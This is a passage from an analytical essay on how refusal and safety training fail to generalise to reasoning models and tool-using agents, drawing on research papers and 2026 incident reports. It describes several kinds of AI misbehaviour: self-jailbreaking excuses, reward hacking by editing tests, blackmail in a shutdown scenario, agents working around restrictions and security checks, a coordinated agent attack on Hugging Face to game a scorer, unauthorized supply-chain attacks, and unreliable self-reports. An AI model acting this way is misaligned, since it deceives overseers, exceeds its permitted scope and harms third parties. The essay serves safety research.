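- If $c$ stays at 4 but an excuse halves $h$, it refuses 50%.
- If both happen, it refuses only 12%.

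In this example, which uses invented numbers, each change makes the other much more harmful, so there may be no single answer to how much of the damage is erosion.

Another of Yong and Bach's experiments suggests that the weakness existed before the reasoning training. When they added s1.1-7B's excuses to the harmful requests, the original Qwen chat model answered them too. Its refusal training had never handled such excuses well, and after reasoning training the model began to produce them without a user's help. On this reading, refusal training does carry over to reasoning, along with its existing weakness to excuses.

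Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the Qwen chat model, adding only 50 examples of reasoning about safety. The unsafe rate fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on the reasoning tests. The same method lowered a Llama model's rate from 81.7% to 8.1%. About 37% of the retrained Qwen model's safe responses still contained a self-jailbreaking excuse, but the model refused anyway. The examples had mostly lowered its compliance rather than stopped the excuses, which again suggests that erosion was a large part of the problem. A comparison with 50 plain refusals would have shown whether the reasoning in the examples mattered.

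### A refusal signal that disappears before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse, then applied the classifier at every position in the chain of thought to find where refusal fails. In models with weak safety, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and leveled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, where fixed markers close the reasoning and the answer begins. This drop, which the researchers call the refusal cliff, was small or absent in safer reasoning models such as Qwen3-Thinking.

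This looks more like a gap in what refusal training covered. A signal for refusal survives the reasoning training but drops sharply at the step from reasoning to answer, which an ordinary chat model doesn't have. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often. The researchers traced the drop to a small share of the attention heads, the separate units within each layer's attention mechanism. Switching off about 3% of them brought the rate of unsafe answers below 10%.

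Yong and Bach, by contrast, found that perceived harmfulness fell while the model was still reasoning. The findings may be compatible, since models represent harmfulness and refusal separately and the studies focused on different models. But Yin and colleagues trained their classifier on states at the end of a text. In the middle of a chain of thought, it may partly respond to the model's remarks that something is illegal, whether or not the model is about to refuse.

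Their repair also needed little data. From 40,000 safety examples, they chose the 700 with the largest drops and used them to train two models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made by imitation. On a set of direct harmful requests, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 32.0% to 5.0% for one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the other. Training on all 40,000 examples lowered the rates to 2.5% and 1.0%.

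In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) describe a related weakness. The 15 recent models they tested almost always refused harmful requests stated outright, but refused far less often when they had to infer the same aims. More reasoning effort narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The models included ordinary chat models as well as reasoning models, so reasoning training can't be the whole cause. As with VLSBench's harmless-sounding questions about risky pictures, the model needs to judge the conclusion it reaches as well as the words it receives.

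### The argument that RLVR leaves refusals alone

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that RLVR can improve reasoning without this damage. Their theory treats each answer as following one of a finite number of paths $r$. For a prompt $x$, $g_x(r)$ is the probability that a path leads to a correct answer, and $s_x(r)$ is the probability that it leads to a safe one. RLVR rewards correctness and charges a price, $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model. The best possible result is

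$$p^*(r\mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g_x(r)/\beta}.$$

This is the same reweighting as in preference training, with correctness in place of the reward model's score. To find what it does to safety, write $w(r) = e^{g_x(r)/\beta}$ for the factor by which each path gains or loses weight. The average safety after training is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{*}[s] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s\,w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}.$$

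Since $\mathbb{E}[s\,w] = \mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[w] + \mathrm{Cov}(s,w)$, the drift is

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s]\big| \;\le\; \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}.$$

Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound, though the two sides are equal in their derivation. If correctness is statistically independent of safety, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

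Take a harmful request that a model refuses with probability 0.9 and answers with probability 0.1, and let $\beta = 1$. If both responses earn the same reward, both gain the same factor $w$, and the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. Now suppose that only compliance earns a reward of 1. Its weight grows by a factor of $e \approx 2.72$, and its new probability is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 2.72}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 2.72} \approx 0.23.$$

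The covariance formula gives the same change of about 13 points.

The penalty for drifting adds very little protection in practice. With $\beta = 0.1$, rewarding only compliance would raise compliance from 10% to over 99.9%, and Cho and colleagues trained with even smaller values, about 0.001 or less. Some recipes omit the penalty, including the one in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), which combines rewards for safety and mathematics. Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case limit for when correctness and safety are related. In the example with $\beta = 1$, that limit is about 44 points, but with a very small $\beta$ it is 300 points, which rules out nothing. The protection the theory predicts therefore depends almost entirely on the reward being unrelated to safety.

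### What the proof leaves out

It seems reasonable to assume that the reward in mathematics training is unrelated to safety. A program that checks sums gives no points for answering a harmful request, so $g$ is zero for every path on that request and the formula predicts no change.

The difficulty is that the proof finds the best distribution of answers for each prompt separately, as if the model kept its answers in a table and training could edit one row at a time. A network uses the same weights for every prompt. Let $z(x')$ be the model's log-odds of refusing a harmful request $x'$, and let $J(x)$ be the training objective on a mathematics problem $x$. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the log-odds by roughly

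$$\Delta z(x') \;\approx\; \eta\,\nabla_\theta z(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta J(x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Nothing in the theorem makes this product zero. The price on drifting doesn't help either, because the objective charges it only on the training prompts, and the harmful request isn't one of them.

Training a model to imitate worked solutions erodes its refusals badly, even though this objective, like RLVR's, covers only mathematics problems. A model that could adjust its response to each prompt separately would learn the solutions and go on refusing exactly as before. So if RLVR erodes refusals less, the reason can't just be that its reward is unrelated to safety, because the worked solutions are unrelated to safety too.

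Huan and colleagues' measurements suggest a better explanation. RLVR reinforces answers the model already sometimes gives, so it may need smaller changes to the network, and fewer of those changes may affect refusals. This is a claim about how training usually goes, so only experiments can support it.

### What Cho and colleagues measured

Researchers tested models on 1,418 prompts from five sets that cover hate speech, physical danger and other harms. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowered the rate of unsafe responses by an average of 3.2 percentage points across six comparisons. Two models trained by imitation had rates 24.8 points higher than their starting model.

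The starting models differ in a way that the averages don't show. The table combines the paper's rates for the five sets, weighted by number of prompts, and includes AIME 2024 accuracy where the paper gives it clearly.

| Starting model | Later training | Unsafe rate | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% → 28.6% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% → 51.1% | 8.6% → 24.0% |
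| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% → 39.4% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% → 15.2% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% → 16.9% | 10.0% → 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% → 13.8% | 13.3% → 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.8% → 25.0% | 13.3% → 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.8% → 44.1% | 13.3% → 53.3% |

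GRPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement learning algorithms. All the average improvement under RLVR comes from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that answered 60% of the harmful requests before RLVR. Only the Instruct models had been through chat training, so only they had many refusals to lose. Their unsafe rates rose under RLVR by 0.6, 2.3 and 4.0 points. The first two increases could be noise, but the third, in the 32-billion-parameter model, is probably too large for that. RLVR therefore seems to have slightly eroded refusals in the Instruct models, though far less than imitation did.

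The other problem is that those models learned little. At 32 billion parameters, RLVR raised the model's AIME score by the equivalent of one problem out of 30 and its accuracy on MATH500, an easier test, from 81.6% to 82.2%. Imitation raised the same model's scores to over 90% on MATH500 and more than half on AIME. A training run that barely changes what a model can do is less likely to change what it refuses. RLVR did teach Qwen2.5-7B a great deal without much effect on its unsafe rate, but that model had only been pretrained.

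### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies agree about training by imitation. Both tested s1.1-32B and found that it answered far more harmful requests than the Qwen chat model it came from. Cho and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 44% for s1.1-32B, while Yong and Bach report at least 60% for every reasoning model they tested. Differences in method could explain this gap.

| | Yong and Bach | Cho and colleagues |
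|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 313, from StrongREJECT | 1,418, from five sets |
| Prompt format | Developer's recommended settings, with 500 tokens of thinking | Bare template ending in "Let's think step by step" |
| Judge | GPT-5, scoring only the final answer | A classifier from HarmBench |
| Counts as unsafe | Anything with at least one useful detail or vague guidance | Clear harmful content, but not vague or very short answers |

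The bare template leaves out the usual chat markers, and Zhao and colleagues had found that the decision to refuse appears after those markers. This may be why Cho and colleagues' chat models already had unsafe rates of 10% to 15% before later training. Higher starting rates and a more lenient judge would both make the damage from that training look smaller.

Results vary even for a single model. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) measured an unsafe rate of 66% on StrongREJECT for the released Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Yong and Bach, who include a coding model made from Qwen3 at that size, report rates below 5% for all their starting models. Qwen3 can answer with or without thinking, so the studies may have tested it in different modes. If so, the same weights were safe in one mode and unsafe in the other, which would be strong evidence of a coverage gap. The papers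 don't settle this, and they also used different judges.

The conflict that remains is about RLVR. Yong and Bach list two of their nine models as trained only by reinforcement learning, and both had high unsafe rates. Neither is a clean test:

- Nvidia's Nemotron model started from one of DeepSeek's reasoning models, as a footnote in the paper says. That model had already learned long reasoning by imitation, which could have eroded its refusals before RLVR began.
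- UniReason is Huan and colleagues' own model, and they trained it from Qwen3-14B-Base. It had no preference training that RLVR could erode, so the low unsafe rate reported for its starting point probably belongs to a different version of Qwen3.

So Yong and Bach's results are not good evidence that RLVR erodes refusals in a chat model, and Cho and colleagues' results show only that a small amount of RLVR does little harm. To settle the matter, researchers could take a chat model that refuses well, train it with RLVR until it reasons as well as s1.1-32B, and then test its refusals with and without thinking.

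### Reasoning about a safety policy

Reasoning can also support refusals. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the method.

1. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the part of the policy that applies to it, and writes a chain of thought and an answer.
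2. A second model scores the results, and the developer throws out the poor ones.
3. The developer removes the policy text from the prompts and trains a model to reproduce the chains of thought and answers. The model has to recall the relevant rules for itself.
4. Reinforcement learning then often improves the model further.

OpenAI used the method on its own reasoning models. According to *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), it reduced both successful jailbreaks and unjustified refusals.

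This is new preference training on the later skill, so its success doesn't show that the earlier refusal training covered reasoning. If anything, a developer would do this after finding that it didn't. But it may widen coverage from then on, because a model that works out a request's consequences can apply a rule to a request unlike any in its training.

Some of Yong and Bach's results fit this. Their 50 safety examples contained only plain harmful requests, yet the repaired model was also much better at refusing disguised ones. Across three kinds of disguise, the unsafe rate fell from 85–92% to 14–17%. On WildJailbreak, which has a much wider range of disguises, it fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. In the Llama version, using all 1,000 examples in the safety dataset instead of 50 lowered the WildJailbreak rate only from 24.6% to 21.4%, so reducing it much further probably takes more varied examples.

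Reasoning also seems to make refusals more selective. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3 models write their own safety examples by telling them that a prompt was harmful and that they should refuse. The researchers then trained the models on the responses that a safety classifier accepted, along with answers to harmless prompts, and compared this with training on refusals that skip the reasoning. Each cell gives the unsafe rate on StrongREJECT, then the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

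| Model | Before | Refusals without reasoning | Refusals with the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.5% / 5.2% | 11.8% / 83.6% | 33.9% / 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% / 1.2% | 5.8% / 61.6% | 9.6% / 2.0% |

Training on bare refusals gave the lowest unsafe rates, but mostly by making the models refuse almost anything that sounded dangerous. Models trained on their own reasoning refused hardly any more harmless prompts than before. In the formula for refusal, this suggests that training on bare refusals raised $b$, while training on reasoned refusals made the models rely more on $a$, which should help with later skills. The larger model also gained more from training on its own reasoning, which makes sense if judging harm well takes some ability.

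Reinforcement learning may be better than imitation for teaching models to answer safely, as it is for teaching mathematics. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that rewarding safe answers improved the safety of reasoning models more than training them to imitate written safety examples. Accuracy on a hard science test was 49.2% before safety training, 49.7% after reinforcement learning and 47.5% after imitation.

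However, *RAPO* (2026) argues that one sentence of judgment, such as noting that the task is harmful, may stop a plain request but is unreliable against a more elaborate one. This is consistent with Yong and Bach's finding that in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly stated in its chain of thought that the request was harmful before excusing it.

Deliberative training can also leave the old behavior in place. Pathmanathan and Huang used larger reasoning models to train six smaller chat models in this way, then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many requests where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe answers had internal representations closer to those of the original chat model, so the trained model may sometimes revert to its earlier behavior. Choosing the answer that least resembled the original model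 reduced unsafe rates on three tests by 28% to 35% in relative terms, but somewhat lowered accuracy on other tasks. This method still helped after a further round of reinforcement learning, so that round hadn't removed the old behavior either.

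## Tool use and long-running agents

Tool use adds actions between a request and an answer, just as long reasoning adds text. An agent is a language model inside a program that runs commands the model writes in a fixed format. The program shows the model the result of each command, and the model then writes the next one. Each command, or tool call, might search the web, send an email or run code. The agents that researchers tested in 2024 typically made a handful of calls per task, while some agents in 2026 run for days.

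Refusal training in conversation rewards a model based on what it writes to a user. Tool calls are also text, so this training could in principle cover them, but they have a different form and can take effect before anyone reads them.

### Harm spread over many steps

For a conversation to cause harm, a person has to ask for something harmful and then act on the answer. An agent acts on its own, and often nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Suppose a user tells an agent to free up space on a shared computer. The agent lists the large folders, finds one that nobody has opened for a year and deletes it, along with a colleague's only copy of her data. The request and the earlier commands were harmless, and the deletion was harmful only because the agent hadn't checked whether the data existed elsewhere.

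Judging each step separately gives weak protection against this kind of harm. If a task has ten steps, and each looks so ordinary that the model has only a 2% chance of stopping there, the chance that it stops at all is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{10} \approx 0.18.$$

A model that recognized the whole plan as harmful might stop 98% of the time.

Longer tasks should produce more unauthorized actions even if the model's dispositions don't erode and its training has no coverage gap. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of an unauthorized action, about 2% of 20-step tasks would include at least one, compared with 63% of 1,000-step tasks. Real steps aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

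Reinforcement learning on tool tasks can also reward misbehavior. In reward hacking, a model earns the reward without doing the task, for instance by changing the tests that check its code. Training then makes the model more likely to cheat again.

From the outside, this can look exactly like a coverage gap. Let $C$ be the unsafe rate in conversation and $T$ the share of tool tasks in which the model does something harmful or unauthorized, both measured before and after the reinforcement learning. Erosion is $C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$, as before. The coverage gap splits into two parts:

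$$T_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{after}} = (T_{\text{before}} - C_{\text{before}}) + \big[(T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})\big].$$

The first part existed before the model earned any reward on tool tasks. The part in square brackets developed during that training, so a motive created by reward would appear there. That part could also grow because the model became skilled enough to do damage. The cleanest control would be a second copy of the model, trained on the same tasks with no reward for cheating.

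### Chat refusals in the agents of 2024

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly harmful tasks in 11 categories, from fraud to terrorism, with variations that bring the total to 440. One task asks the agent to find someone who makes fake passports and order one. The tools were imitations that returned invented search results and sent no real emails. Each task needed between two and eight tools. The harm score gave partial credit for each part of the task the agent completed, so an agent that complied but did the task badly scored low.

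When users simply asked, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the tasks, GPT-4o mini 22%, GPT-4o 48.9%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 78.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2% and the largest Llama 3.1 model 88.3%. The researchers concluded that safety training may not fully transfer to agents. Two other studies from around the same time, one of them on web-browsing agents, similarly found that models that wouldn't explain how to do something harmful would often do it. The browser researchers suggested that a long prompt full of web page contents looks very different from the short exchanges in safety training.

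A low refusal rate on agent tasks doesn't by itself show that refusal training fails to carry over to them, because the same model might also refuse little in conversation. This may partly explain Mistral Large 2's low rate. It is also unclear whether these models learned to use tools before or after their refusal training, so the results are better evidence of how widely refusals apply than of how the order of training affects them.

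Preference training sometimes affected only part of a task. Some agents refused only after they had made several tool calls. GPT-4o occasionally carried on with a task but changed its content, writing a post that discouraged self-harm when the user wanted one that encouraged it, or a respectful message instead of an insulting one. In these cases, the model didn't refuse to use the tool, but its trained values still affected what it wrote with it.

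### Whether better foresight closes the gap

One reply to these findings is that early agents were bad at foreseeing consequences. The harm is explicit in a question about making a weapon, but a model choosing its next tool call has to work out what the call will lead to. If this is the whole problem, refusals should improve as models become more capable, even without new safety training, because the model's judgment of harm, $h$ in the formula $\sigma(a\,h + b\,s - c)$, would rise.

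Andriushchenko and colleagues tried several instructions that bear on this. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each model refused.

| Instructions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.9% | 85.2% | 1.1% |
| Reason step by step | 47.7% | 87.1% | 3.8% |
| Alternate reasoning with actions | 61.7% | 93.2% | 10.6% |
| Refuse harmful tasks | 82.6% | 95.1% | 32.7% |

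Alternating written reasoning with actions raised refusals by 8 to 13 points in all three models, which supports the reply about foresight. But telling GPT-4o to refuse harmful tasks raised its refusal rate by 34 points. That instruction can't improve a model's foresight, so GPT-4o could probably already recognize many of the tasks as harmful and did them anyway. Some of the increase may be general caution, since the instruction could also make a model refuse harmless tasks.

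Differences between models also suggest that what developers train a model to refuse matters at least as much as how capable it is. Mistral Large 2 had the highest harm score of any model on plain requests, which means it was both willing to do the tasks and good at them. In *SafeArena* (2025), a test of agents on websites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of plainly worded harmful tasks, while Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused, even when the wording was openly offensive.

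*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing what models write with the tool calls they make. In 33.6% of the harmful tool calls in its tests, the model also wrote a genuine refusal in the same turn. Poor foresight can't explain those cases, because the model had judged the request well enough to refuse it. Poor foresight could still explain many of the other cases.

This is a problem for Pope's argument that constraining a model's words would also constrain the actions they describe, because in these cases the verbal refusal had no effect on the action. But Pope was thinking of a model that plans in language and then acts on the plan, and a refusal addressed to the user may not be part of any plan.

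The researchers also fine-tuned some models on written refusals. For three combinations of model and training recipe, they found evidence that this training reduced harmful tool calls as well, without disrupting the harmless behavior they tested. Other combinations gave inconclusive results, and the pilot used only one run of each. Training on text refusals can therefore transfer to tool use, but developers can't rely on it to do so.

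### When reward teaches a model to cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. They trained a model on coding tasks where cheating could earn the reward. The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved more broadly, much as GPT-4o did after training on insecure code. The researchers then gave it RLHF with chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

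In this study, the reward created the motive, and the later safety training covered conversation better than work with tools. The argument about later skills concerns skills gained after safety training, but this model could already write code and cheat when its safety training began. The study therefore tests how broadly safety training applies, and the training was too narrow even for a skill the model already had.

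MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that the broader misalignment fell substantially when the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated about as much, so its wider behavior seems to have depended on what the cheating implied about the assistant.

Dubiński and colleagues ran simpler experiments with OpenAI's models to test how well ordinary chat data repairs this sort of damage. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers to the usual open questions nearly disappeared. When told to format its answers as Python code, the model gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, but still only 0.41% of the time.

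That small remainder suggests that chat training can cover a code-like format fairly well when it comes last. Mixing the two kinds of data in a single round worked much worse. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time in the Python format but less than 0.4% of the time without it, so a developer who ran only the usual questions would have missed the problem.

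The same team found an exception to the earlier result about insecure code written for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on this code behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question also mentioned class materials and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. At least in some models, a harmless explanation for bad behavior in training can evidently trigger bad behavior later.

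Telling a model during training that bad behavior is acceptable can have the same side effect. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions while instructing it to do so. When they repeated the instruction word for word and asked unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, so the lower figure probably better predicts how a production system would behave, though the experiment used ordinary fine-tuning.

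### Why chat training did not cover Claude's tool use

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent that reads company email learns that an employee is about to have it shut down and that he is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, tried to blackmail him.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations for such behavior: the training meant to shape Claude's conduct might have accidentally rewarded it, the rest of the training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have had a gap. They mostly blame a gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. They believe that when the model faced a dilemma of this sort, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had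 learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave.

They checked this by changing the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a name other than Claude, although the rate was still high when it was called Claude. The effect of the safety training seems to depend partly on the name, the kind of surface feature that $s$ represents in the refusal formula.

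The researchers then compared several ways of closing the gap. The table gives the rate of misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three dilemmas about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Tokens of text | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Agents behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the agents reasoning about their values | about 30 million | 3% |
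| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations that advise users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The most important result comes from training on advice conversations. In these, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The assistant faces no dilemma itself and uses no tools. Training on these conversations improved the model's own conduct with tools as much as training on 28 times as much text about agents in dilemmas. The wide reading of the argument's third premise implies that training without tool use could not have produced this improvement.

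The result depended on unusually good conversations, though. In the last stage of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped this stage, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. Demonstrations of good conduct without much reasoning also did little, even when they closely matched the test. The model seems to have carried over the reasons for acting well, which apply whether or not it is using a tool.

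In a smaller experiment, the researchers changed only the setting of reinforcement learning on harmful chat requests, adding descriptions of tools and longer, more varied instructions. The model never needed the tools, but its behavior in the dilemmas still improved somewhat faster than with the plain chat version. The refusal formula may explain why. When harmful requests come in many formats, the model earns less reward by following a rule that depends on format than one that depends on harm.

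Before any chat training, Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories were about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical later fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended behavior they were trained on earlier. This is much like the mixture of policies that Barzdukas and colleagues studied, where training strengthens whichever policy starts ahead.

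These experiments support Anthropic's explanation but do less to rule out the alternatives. Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, and that even a baseline model became better aligned during it. But they ran that test on tasks chosen to reduce harmful behavior. It doesn't show that the improvements would survive training that rewards a model for finishing a task, or rule out that such training contributed to Claude 4's behavior. The researchers also say that their methods probably wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety training in agents persists when developers then optimize for helpfulness, which gives some reason to hope that later training won't erode it.

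A test that resembles a model's training can also miss gaps in what that training covered. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate on the test fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training.

### Persistence and forgotten instructions

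OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff asked it to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post its results only on Slack. The task came from a public benchmark whose instructions were to post results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions that should have prevented this, and then published its work.

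Nobody had asked for anything harmful, and testing with harmful requests would not have revealed the problem. Earlier models didn't publish their results, but only because they gave up when they met the restrictions. Their low rate of unauthorized actions was partly due to a lack of persistence, just as a model with poor Tamil can look safe because its Tamil answers are nonsense. A jump in such actions with a more persistent model is therefore weak evidence that its values have changed.

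In another case, the model searched for private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and reported doing so in its comments to the user. This could be a coverage gap, where safety training on shorter tasks never taught the model to respect such limits, or a habit from training that rewards overcoming obstacles. OpenAI doesn't give results from before and after that training, so we can't tell which.

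OpenAI did identify one simpler cause. Its models became worse at remembering instructions as a run went on, and a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. This is a failure of ability, because a model can't follow an instruction it has forgotten. Fixing it made the model safer, as the reply about foresight would predict.

The company paused access, retrained the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole series of actions and can stop a session. It reports no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after it restored access. Because the company made both changes at once, that record doesn't show how the retrained model would behave without the monitor.

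### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier that month, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software, and the instructions told each agent to use one particular weakness. This is impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs in the test, and agents given those programs began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

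*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that work on AI risk, describes what followed. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

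OpenAI had turned off the separate filters that normally screen Sol for hacking, because the test was about hacking. But as far as the investigators know, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse. The models had some preference training, and it did not prevent the attack.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realized that the activity was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their "peers." Poor foresight is therefore not a good explanation. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that declined because it considered the activity malicious. The agents that joined resemble the reasoning models that correctly labeled a request as harmful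 and then found a reason to help.

Reward seems likely to have created a motive that was part of the cause. The agents put enormous effort into getting a passing score on tasks they believed were impossible. OpenAI has also said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training as early as May, so training may have rewarded agents that used them.

However, some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help others. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the explanation, because an agent trying only to maximize its own score would have had little reason to do that. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might account for the behavior, but the investigators had no mandate to look into this. Refusal training could also have left a gap, because training built around human users' requests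 would teach a model little about how to respond to an invitation from another agent.

The report doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Its scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, and it gives no comparable results from conversation or from earlier versions of the models. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehavior. That would be a much more direct test for a motive created by reward than the agents' stated reasons are.

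### A more persistent model that OpenAI did not release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had already done worse than its predecessors in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran the model in simulated environments with OpenAI's standard safeguards off and counted how often it carried out an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests.

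The institute found that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway because it seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. If better foresight were enough to make agents behave, we would expect the opposite trend. But a supply-chain attack also takes skill, so part of the rise may come from greater ability, and in some runs the model may have acted as it did because it suspected it was in a simulation.

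OpenAI planned to release an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, says the new version was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. It was also more likely to continue without asking the user for permission and less reliable in describing what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

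GPT-6 Astra could already carry out long tasks with tools, so a newly learned skill doesn't explain this decline. If OpenAI ran the same tests on both versions, the result is closer to erosion, because the model became worse at respecting limits during those tasks. Unusually, the loss may have come from rewarding something developers want.

A rough calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose an agent that reaches the edge of its authority asks for permission 90% of the time and carries on the other 10%. In training, carrying on completes the task in 60% of cases and asking completes it in only 20%, perhaps because no user is there to answer. With a reward of 1 for a completed task and $\beta = 0.1$, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of carrying on by

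$$e^{(0.6-0.2)/0.1} = e^{4} \approx 55.$$

The agent now carries on about 86% of the time. This happens even though the reward has no term for permission, because asking leads to success less often. The theory behind RLVR would also predict harm here, since success and staying within authority are no longer statistically independent. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not said that its training worked this way.

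Agents can also break limits during training, which may then reward the behavior. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a separate incident on September 20, when an agent other than GPT-6.1 Astra reached a public chatbot during training, although it was supposed to work offline. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused other training and tool use with its most capable models.

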